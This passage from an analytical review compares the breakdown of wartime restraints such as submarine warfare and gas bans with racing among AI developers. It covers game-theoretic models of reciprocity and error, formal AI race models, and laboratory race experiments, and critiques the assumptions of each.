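Morrow found that first violations became less likely as a war went on, whereas they should become more likely if competition wore restraints down gradually. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days and by more than half in the first month. States that saw an advantage in breaking a rule usually did so early. Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would do so within five days was about five in six. Morrow cautions that these dates do not prove that the second violation was retaliation, because both sides may have planned to break the rule anyway.

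He also looked for first violations that came after at least a year of war and led to frequent major breaches. He found nine, and only one, by Serbia in 1915, came from a side that was clearly losing. This suggests desperate governments are not usually the first to break the rules. But Germany's 1917 decision would not count as a first violation, because Germany had first broken the rules two years earlier. Dates of first violations are therefore a poor guide to necessity claims like Holtzendorff's, in which a government returns to a practice it had given up.

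Researchers coding with hindsight can also mistake an accident for a policy. Morrow dates Germany's first violation at sea in the Second World War to 3 September 1939, the day the Athenia was sunk, and calls it the adoption of unrestricted submarine warfare. But Germany did not order general attacks without warning until October. The violation appears to be an early attempt to gain an advantage, but in this case it was one officer's mistake.

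Morrow found little sign that states answered violations in one area of law by breaking the rules in another. He tested 28 combinations of issues and found five statistically significant links, where chance would produce about three. Two of the five were the opposite of what retaliation would produce. This helps explain how the ban on gas survived the collapse of the limits on submarines and bombing.

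### Why good intentions are not enough

Morrow describes several problems that can defeat a rule. The simplest is that a government chooses to break it. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in the 1980s as its military position weakened, although both countries had joined the 1925 treaty banning such weapons. The others can arise even when a government generally wants to comply.

*Opportunistic violation* means breaking a rule to seize an immediate advantage, without a general policy of ignoring it. Morrow illustrates the temptation with Britain's sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, which killed 321 sailors. Britain had announced that it would attack Argentine warships within a zone around the Falkland Islands. The cruiser was outside the zone, but British commanders saw it as a threat and the cabinet changed the rules to allow the attack. Morrow does not consider the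 sinking a violation of Britain's treaty obligations, so it is a clearer example of a government abandoning its own limit than of a breach of law.

A government can also read a rule in its own favor. Germany argued that its chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 was legal because the treaty banned only gas in projectiles, and the chlorine had been released from cylinders. Britain and France then used cylinders too, and in 1916 France began using gas shells, which the treaty clearly banned. Germany relied on a similar gap in the rules in February 1916, when it announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as warships.

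Combatants may abuse the protection that a rule gives them. In the Pacific, Japanese soldiers sometimes showed a white flag to lure Americans into the open, and American troops responded by refusing to take prisoners. Britain's Q-ships created the same difficulty for submarines.

Governments also have imperfect control over the people who carry out their promises. Morrow quotes a press account of Pittard, an American commander in Iraq who limited his men's use of even nonlethal force against civilians because he feared discipline would break down.

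The enemy has to judge a government's intentions from what it can see, and noise makes this harder. In 1942 Japan said it would apply the 1929 convention on prisoners of war with any necessary changes, but the Allies could not check whether it did because the camps were behind Japanese lines. The sinking of the Athenia involved both poor control and noise.

### Complete bans and partial rules

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw lessons from a wider range of cases, from papal bans on the crossbow to Cold War missile treaties. They argue that governments want to limit a weapon when its horrors seem to outweigh its military value. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear it is, whether countries can comply and verify that others do, and how many countries must agree.

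The submarine rules fell short on nearly all of these conditions. Submarines were valuable, the treaties left "merchant ship" undefined, commanders could break the rules by mistake, and Germany could blame mines for ships its submarines had sunk. The 1922 treaty never took effect because one signatory did not ratify it.

Lamberth and Scharre think complete bans survive wars better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. With a complete ban, any use is a violation, so enemies need not argue about whether a target was lawful. A simple ban also makes it easier to stigmatize the weapon. They contrast the bans on chemical weapons, land mines and cluster munitions with the rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed attacks on only some targets. They think the complicated missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were an exception because only two countries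 had to agree and the treaties limited weapons in peacetime.

Their argument has a serious difficulty because, by their own account, arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments may accept complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without, so a weapon's low value could explain both why it was banned and why the ban lasted. The submarine record cannot be used to separate the effect of a simple rule from that of a weapon's low value, because the one attempt at a simple rule, the 1922 promise not to use submarines against trade at all, never took effect.

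The evidence on whether clarity matters is also mixed. Morrow reports in one passage that legal clarity had little real effect on how strongly states responded to violations, but in another that they responded more strongly to clear violations. Few of his cases with shared treaties involved disputed violations, so his data may not settle the question.

The gas treaty shows that a conditional commitment can last. Lamberth and Scharre note that before ratifying the 1925 ban, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any country failed to comply. Under that condition, any wartime accident could have ended the ban. The ban survived between Britain and Germany because neither was looking for a reason to use gas, whereas German submarine officers sought more freedom to attack.

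Lamberth and Scharre treat fear of retaliation as the main reason for compliance and use it to explain Hitler's early restraint in bombing British cities. That fear may explain why he did not bomb them first, but it does not explain why Germany held back in May 1940, after British bombs had already fallen on its territory.

### The submarine precedent for military AI

Lamberth and Scharre compare military AI to the new weapons of the industrial age, which the leading powers discussed at more than 15 meetings between 1868 and 1938. In their view, the limits on submarines failed because diplomats had not foreseen how submarines would fight, not because governments could not define a submarine. They argue that the rules might have worked better if the balance between submarines and merchant ships had developed differently.

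Governments face similar uncertainty about how armed forces will use AI, and some other conditions are worse. AI has so many uses that a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a ban on industrial technology in the nineteenth century. A weapon with advanced software can look the same as one without it, and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest limits on narrow uses and on features that rivals can observe. If governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, not just those controlled by AI. This would have the advantage of a complete ban within a narrow class of weapons, but armed forces would have to give up some weapons that nobody objected to.

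Lin (2017) is more pessimistic, arguing that navies ignored humanitarian concerns when following the submarine rules made them less effective in combat, and that the laws of war could also be ignored once AI-enabled weapons are common. New America's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016) reports that Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war, also saw submarine warfare as an instructive parallel for the question of whether any standard of human control would survive a conflict with a comparably strong enemy that used fully autonomous weapons. Bell (2025) groups unrestricted submarine warfare with land mines and some drone strikes as precedents for a loss of human control and accountability.

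Lin's summary fits the decisions of 1917 and 1941 well, but not the months after the Sussex pledge. In those months Germany accepted a loss of combat effectiveness because an outside power, the United States, could do it greater harm.

That exception also limits how far these studies apply to AI companies. All of Legro's and Morrow's cases come from wars, and Morrow chose the laws of war partly because states already at war have no higher authority to enforce their obligations. Companies compete under governments that can bind them all to the same rule, so the wartime rates of violation and retaliation may not hold for them. Those rates may be more relevant to rival states developing military AI, but that comparison is also uncertain because Morrow measured conduct only after fighting had begun.

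## Formal models of reciprocity, error and racing

Researchers can change one condition in a mathematical model and leave the others alone. This lets them address questions that the historical record cannot answer, such as what Germany would have done in 1917 if it had expected to gain half as much, or how long the limits of 1939 would have lasted if no commander had made a mistake. The answers are only as reliable as the assumptions, and the models of an AI race use numbers that nobody has measured.

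### How large gains defeat a threat

Game theorists usually study reciprocity with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players each choose whether to keep a rule or violate it, without knowing what the other will choose. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) made one version famous. In that version, each player gets 3 points if both keep the rule and 1 point if both violate it. If only one violates it, the violator gets 5 points and the other player gets none.

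In a single round, a player earns more by violating, whether the other player complies (5 points instead of 3) or violates (1 instead of 0). Both players therefore violate and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by complying. Repeating the game does not solve the problem if the players know which round is the last. They will violate in that round because nothing comes after it, so they have no reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

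If the contest has no known end, a threat can work. Suppose a point in the next round is worth *w* points now, where *w* is between 0 and 1. This weight on the future is low for a player who is impatient or who expects the contest to end soon. Suppose also that each player will respond to any violation by violating forever. Restraint then earns 3 points in every round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Violation earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

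*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If a lone violator gets 9 points instead of 5, the threshold rises to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. A government that gives the future a weight of 0.6 would keep the rule at 5 points and break it at 9, although its enemy threatens the same retaliation in both cases. This expresses a necessity claim in numbers. Holtzendorff's memorandum changed both sides of the calculation. It raised the estimated gain from a violation and left Germany little to protect after August 1917. The calculation depends on what a government believes, so a wrong forecast can lead it to break a rule as easily as a correct one.

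A payoff of 9 conflicts with Axelrod's definition of the game, which requires mutual restraint to yield more than taking turns as violator and victim. Taking turns would now average 4.5 points. Enemies at war could hardly arrange to take turns, though, and the mismatch with the definition does not affect the threshold.

An outside power can lower the threshold. If a third party fined players 2 points for each violation, a lone violator would get 3 points, the same as for mutual restraint, so even a player who cared nothing for the future would have no reason to break the rule. The American threat to Germany after the attack on the Sussex worked roughly this way.

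Permanent retaliation is an extreme response. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to play the game against one another, and the simplest of the 14 entries, *tit-for-tat*, won. It starts with restraint and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries.

Tit-for-tat deters less than a permanent threat because it retaliates only once for each violation. A player who violates once and then returns to restraint gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so tit-for-tat deters only players who weight the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If a violation yields 9 points, the violator gains 6 and still loses only 3, so tit-for-tat cannot deter the violation even if the player weights both rounds equally. Lawful reprisals have the same weakness, because they too must end when the violation does.

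### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Axelrod's programs always made the move their rules specified. Now suppose that each player occasionally does the opposite by accident. If both use tit-for-tat, the result of each round depends only on the round before.

| Last round | A's payoff | Next round with no mistake | Next round if one player errs |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | Both restrain | One violates |
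| Only A violates | 5 | Only B violates | Both restrain, or both violate |
| Only B violates | 0 | Only A violates | Both restrain, or both violate |
| Both violate | 1 | Both violate | One violates |

A single mistake starts a feud in which the players take turns violating. Only another mistake can end it, and that mistake is as likely to lead to constant mutual violation as to mutual restraint.

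To find the long-run average, let *e* be the chance that a player errs in any round. The chance of moving to mutual restraint is (1 − *e*)² if both restrained in the last round, *e*(1 − *e*) if only A violated, the same if only B did, and *e*² if both did. These four chances add up to 1, and so do the corresponding chances for each of the other three outcomes. In the long run, the pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in each row of the table. Each player violates half the time and averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives this result in general form. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* also points out that two players who toss a coin in every round do equally well.

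The size of *e* does not change this average, but it affects how soon the first mistake occurs. If each player errs once in a thousand rounds, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds, and a short contest might end before then. The sinking of the Athenia is an example of an early mistake.

### Forgiveness and its price

A player using *generous tit-for-tat* restrains after a rival's restraint and sometimes restrains after a violation as well. Suppose both players forgive one violation in three and err in 5 percent of rounds. After a rival's restraint, a player restrains with probability 0.95. After a violation, the probability is 0.35, because the player forgives one time in three and carries this out 95 percent of the time, and otherwise means to retaliate but restrains by accident 5 percent of the time. If *x* is the long-run share of rounds in which a player restrains, then

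*x* = 0.95*x* + 0.35(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.35/0.40 = 87.5%.

The average payoff rises from 2.25 to about 2.86. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that people who did well in noisy games were also slow to retaliate.

A hostile rival can exploit forgiveness. Leaving mistakes aside, a rival that violates in every round gets 5 points in the third of rounds when it is forgiven and 1 point in the rest, or 2.33 on average, while the forgiving player averages only 0.67. If the victim used ordinary tit-for-tat, both would get about 1 point a round. The rival still gets less than the 3 points a round it could have had from mutual restraint, and constant violation would earn it more only if the victim forgave more than half the time.

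Occasional cheating is harder to stop. One violation gains the cheat 2 points. If the cheat then returns to restraint, it faces retaliation two times in three and loses 3 points each time, so its expected loss is also 2 points. Forgiving one violation in three is therefore the most a side can do without making occasional cheating profitable, and a rival that values the next round less than this one would still gain by cheating. A cheat can also pass off a deliberate violation as an accident, as German submarine commanders did when they falsified their logs.

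Forgiveness is riskier when the gain from violating is larger. If a lone violator gets 9 points, a player who always violates against the same forgiving player averages 3.67, which is better than mutual restraint. A government that suspects its enemy has a strong claim of necessity therefore has good reason not to overlook an incident, even one that really was a mistake.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who breaks the rules by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without retaliating in turn. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) conclude that generosity works well against players who have not adapted to noise, but that contrition restores cooperation faster when the other players have adapted. Contrition requires the party at fault to know that it erred and to act accordingly. Germany came closer to this after sinking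 the *Arabic* than after sinking the *Athenia*.

Imhof and his colleagues favor a strategy called *win-stay, lose-shift*. A player repeats its last move after getting 3 or 5 points and changes it after getting 0 or 1. If both players use this strategy, a mistake causes one round of mutual violation, and then both return to restraint. Imhof and his colleagues studied populations in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. Win-stay, lose-shift took over from constant restraint, constant violation and tit-for-tat if players gained more than twice as much from receiving restraint as they lost by showing it. Tit-for-tat never took over, though it helped win-stay, lose-shift by displacing constant violators. But a player using win-stay, lose-shift shows restraint every second round against an enemy that always violates the rule. With Axelrod's payoffs, that enemy averages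 3 points, as much as it would get by keeping the rule, so the strategy would suit few navies.

### Violations that are not retaliation

Morrow's data on compliance showed enemies behaving alike. Morrow also built models in which violations spread even though no one is punishing anyone else. The battlefield model in *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) pairs enemy soldiers at random, and each decides whether to honor a rule or violate it. Soldiers differ in how much they dislike violating it. Some would violate it for gain, and others only because they fear the other soldier will.

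A numerical example shows how much that fear can matter. Suppose a fifth of soldiers on each side would violate the rule even if they were sure the enemy would honor it, and that being the only one to honor it is 10 percent worse than a fight in which both sides violate. Morrow's equations then have three stable expectations. If soldiers expect few violations, about 23 percent commit them. If they expect many, about 87 percent do. If they expect everyone to violate, all of them do. The soldiers, their temptations and the dangers are the same in each case, and no one is retaliating for earlier acts. A submarine commander in 1915 who stayed underwater because the next merchant ship might ram him acted on this kind of expectation. A chronological record of violations can therefore look like tit-for-tat erosion when each side is protecting itself from what it expects next.

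In Morrow's model of governments, war is a series of battles that move the two sides toward victory or defeat. Violating a rule improves a side's chance in the next battle but also has drawbacks. A government violates when the difference between winning and losing that battle is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks, whether or not the enemy is violating. This difference grows as the side gets closer to final victory, so a rule is most at risk when a government thinks victory is near. That matches Morrow's finding that few late first violations came from a side that was clearly losing, and it fits Holtzendorff's promise of victory within five months better than it fits his warnings of exhaustion.

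### The first model of an AI race

In all of these models, a violation hurts the other side, but reckless AI development could also hurt the developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started the formal study of this problem. It was first a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls as the enmity between them rises, from 1 at zero enmity, when it does not mind who wins, to 0 at full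 enmity, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams choose only once, so they cannot punish a reckless rival in a later round. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one-half, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. If their enmity falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Five teams at full enmity each choose one-fifth, which gives an 80 percent chance of disaster.

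If the same two teams, at full enmity, know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous outcome gradually, each reducing safety a little in response to the others, which would resemble the erosion at sea in 1939. But the model gives only the end point, so it cannot show whether teams would get there by small steps.

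### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how much faster labs develop AI when they race than they would under a common rule, and why. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

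Delay reduces danger because safety researchers keep learning. In the main scenario, each month of their work cuts the danger still ahead by about 8 percent. Delay also adds danger because labs spend longer running models that are already dangerous. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

Labs race for two reasons beyond ordinary impatience. First, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the business of all of them. A lab deciding whether to speed up counts only the threat to its own business and ignores the equal threat to its two rivals, which is two-thirds of the industry's expected loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent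 of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Under a common rule, which cannot change who wins the prize, a lab will accept another month of delay if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 are due to impatience, 0.5 to ignoring rivals' losses, and about 7.5 to the lab's concern that delay will let a rival win.

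| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with speed irrelevant to the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

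The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50 percent research share is also an assumption, so none of these numbers is an estimate of what will happen. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would behave as assumed. The model therefore calculates what a common rule would change if labs raced at this speed, but it does not show that they do.

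The common rule's very low risk also depends on assuming that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69 they have nearly 3,000 times their initial computing power and can finish the takeoff using a tiny fraction of it. Companies seem unlikely to keep adding computing power on that scale for almost six years while hardly using it for research. The version with a 12-month limit on delay is more realistic, but it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

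Gan also tries a lower starting danger of 25 percent, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8 percent. The direction of the result is the same, but the explanation for racing changes. At 75 percent, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if labs already count all the danger they create. At 25 percent, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent, and the ignored danger matters more than the contest when averaged over the two orders. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. With a starting danger that low, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and the ignored danger alone would make labs go faster than it assumes.

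### Restraint by one lab, and audits for all

If one lab slows to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, because each now has one serious competitor instead of two and gains less from speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the drop that would occur if all three labs followed the same limit. But if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's business, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

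In Gan's model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. Each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could reduce danger by making labs do more safety work, but labs would offset some of that reduction by going faster. If every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, racing labs would use the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

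This result follows almost directly from Gan's setup, in which labs choose only how fast to go and the accord does not restrict that choice. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well audits work. Audits might also help indirectly by showing labs what their rivals are doing, but the model cannot represent this because its labs choose one pace at the start and never react to what they learn.

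### When rivals can watch and respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that react to each other. Each chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to top speed, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger as long as the leading firm does not get ahead of safety knowledge. Once it does, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety knowledge.

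Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of 0.5. A firm that slows down alone gives up 1, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, compares with these two numbers.

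- Below 0.5, both firms would rather race than pace together, and no promise to keep pacing can last.
- From 0.5 to 1, each firm will pace if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1, racing is so dangerous that a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In the middle range, as in Morrow's battlefield, the obstacle is what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms that prefer pacing can still be stuck in a race, because neither can end it by slowing down alone. If they are already pacing, a threat to race forever after any departure is enough to keep them pacing. A firm that cheats gains nothing before the punishment starts, unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, because its rival sees the change and speeds up immediately.

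That advantage disappears if firms can hide their progress. Because AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see each advance only after a fixed lag. A cheat can race unseen for that long, and its rival can never make up the lead. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and open racing is worth 0.345, so neither would cheat in full view. A firm that could hide its racing forever would get 0.417. Once the lag exceeds about 0.6 of the model's time units, a firm does better by cheating. Outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest the evaluation group METR as an example.

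Better observation does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. If news of a stop travels slowly, it is possible that neither firm ever stops, because its rival would learn of it too late to follow. If news travels faster, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first and then follow. The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, both may stop at once or neither may stop, and somewhat faster detection can make an early stop harder to achieve by reducing the disadvantage of waiting. The early stop becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

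### How the assumptions differ

| Model | Rivals | What they can observe | Harm they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with errors | Two | Every past move, including mistakes | None beyond the low payoff when both violate |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | No capabilities, their own, or everyone's, before a single choice | A disaster caused by the winner |
| Gan | Three in the main scenario | Nothing they can react to, since each sets one constant pace | A catastrophe at any lab |
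| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Two | Rival's progress, immediately or after a fixed lag | A disaster whose risk depends on the leader's distance ahead of safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh, permanent stopping | Two | Rival's stop, immediately or after a random delay | A disaster whose risk ends when both stop |

The results on information conflict mostly because the models differ in whether rivals can respond. In the 2013 model, a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. In the pacing model, a firm can use it to punish cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. AI companies see one another's releases every few months and can adjust, which suggests that the pacing model fits them better. But if they come to believe that the first to reach some level of capability will win for good, their situation is close to the 2013 model, in which each team chooses only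 once, and to a known last round, in which Axelrod's players have no reason for restraint.

All the AI models differ from the submarine case because they include shared harm. Sinking a merchant ship without warning did not in itself endanger Germany's own ships, so the German government's restraint depended on what Britain or the United States might do in return. A lab that might destroy itself has a reason to slow down whatever its rivals do. The strength of that reason depends on how much danger the lab believes in, and a lab that thinks the risk is small falls in the range where racing is the only stable outcome.

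In Gan's model, labs also race harder when they have more rivals. Two labs put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Results for two firms may therefore understate racing in an industry with more.

In all of the race models, firms may learn of a rival's progress late but never misread it, so the models leave out the kind of error that ruins tit-for-tat. In practice, a lab that made an unexpected discovery could look like one that had broken its word, and under a threat to race forever, a single false alarm would end the pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a gentler arrangement, in which the firm that has moved ahead waits for the other to catch up before both continue at the pace of safety. This works like contrition and could correct an accidental lead, unless the leader is already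 so far beyond safety that it would rather keep going.

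## Laboratory experiments on races and retaliation

Formal models show what calculating players would do in a race, but people may not calculate that way. In an experiment, researchers can set the danger and the prize and record every move, whereas historians of submarine warfare have to work from incomplete records.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and randomly paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 to 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 to 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

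The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them.

Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent that differed between groups. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds.

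Of 471 recruits, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. It starts with the second round because it examines how players responded to earlier moves.

### The failed predictions

The results did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered publicly before collecting data. The first was that players would choose Safe more often when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices.

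The table compares what players did with what they could expect to earn under the game's rules in a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Cap on setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Safe once, then Unsafe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 17 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 17 points | 56% |
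| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 17 points | 56% |

Two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn less than half as much as two Safe players when the cap was 60 percent, and about an eighth as much when it was 90 percent. Yet players in both groups chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some may not have worked out the odds, and the 100-point prize was worth only £2. With such low stakes, the experiment is a poor guide to how a company or government would weigh a threat to its survival.

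Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing that players in the other groups had not behaved as expected. This group did choose Unsafe more often, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they recruited this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in models that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

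### How players responded to their rivals

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest version of their main model, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move is 0.607, so the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after such a move. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. These figures apply to players who had themselves just chosen Safe and were at an average position in the race.

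The size of the effect depends on the model. The preregistered type of model gives a coefficient of 0.282, or odds about 1.3 times as high, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. That model includes a separate baseline level of Unsafe play for each pair, and this baseline can absorb some of what the other model counts as an effect of the rival's last move. If both players in a pair chose Unsafe often because they copied each other early on, the lower figure would understate the effect.

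Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, but this result is only marginally significant in the fullest model.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was a full step ahead had about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the model leaves out the first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. All these variables together explain little of the variation in players' choices.

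The pattern resembles tit-for-tat erosion, but players may have copied a rival's Unsafe move to avoid losing the race rather than to punish the rival. The researchers also did not control when a rival chose Unsafe, so the association does not prove that one move caused the next. Having a computer change some moves at random would test this better. The participants had never promised to play Safe, and many chose Unsafe in the first round, so the experiment is more about how risky behavior spreads than about how an accepted rule breaks down.

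### Four strategies

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. *Conditionally Safe* is tit-for-tat, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival, and *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* does the same but starts with Unsafe. The researchers calculated what each strategy would earn against the others and simulated a population in which players tend to imitate successful strategies and sometimes switch at random.

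A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then plays Safe beats a rival who always plays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent cap, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always played Safe. Unconditional restraint is therefore never stable in this model. The stable strategies start with Unsafe when the cap is 10 or 60 percent, and only tit-for-tat is stable when it is 90 percent.

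Tit-for-tat does well at 90 percent partly because the player who loses the race is safe. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a tit-for-tat player finishes half a step behind, gets no prize and keeps about 17 points. Matching the rival from the start would leave both with an expected 7 points. A real company could not protect itself from a shared catastrophe by coming second, so this incentive to stay behind might not exist in an AI race.

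*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that if players strongly favor whatever earns most, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent under the three caps. The participants' actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making imitation much weaker, so that a player comparing two strategies picks one that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time. They also had the model's players switch strategies at random more often. The fit is only weak evidence that people played this way, because they chose the four strategies after seeing the data and none of the four responds to a player's position in the race.

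### Whether people forgive accidents

Players in the race always knew that an Unsafe move was deliberate. Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens when a harmful move might be an accident. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group. In most groups, a computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

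In the table, *leniency* is how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first violation. *Forgiveness* is how often a player who had stopped cooperating after a violation started again in the next round.

| Points given to partner | Error rate | Cooperation overall | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
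| 5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The paper gives both figures for leniency in the first row, and by either one, players were much less lenient when cooperation was worth little. When it was worth more, most let a first violation pass, and they did so more often if it could have been an accident. Many said afterward that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. In 2016, Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study by Fudenberg and colleagues.

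The generous strategies that theorists propose forgive some violations at random, but these players more often waited for a second or third violation before retaliating. When cooperation was worth most, few players used ordinary tit-for-tat, and the researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift when errors were common. Lenient strategies also scored well. In the 8-point group with frequent errors, the best of the strategies people used earned about 30 points per game, while constant violation earned about 21. In the 3-point group, however, constant violation earned the most.

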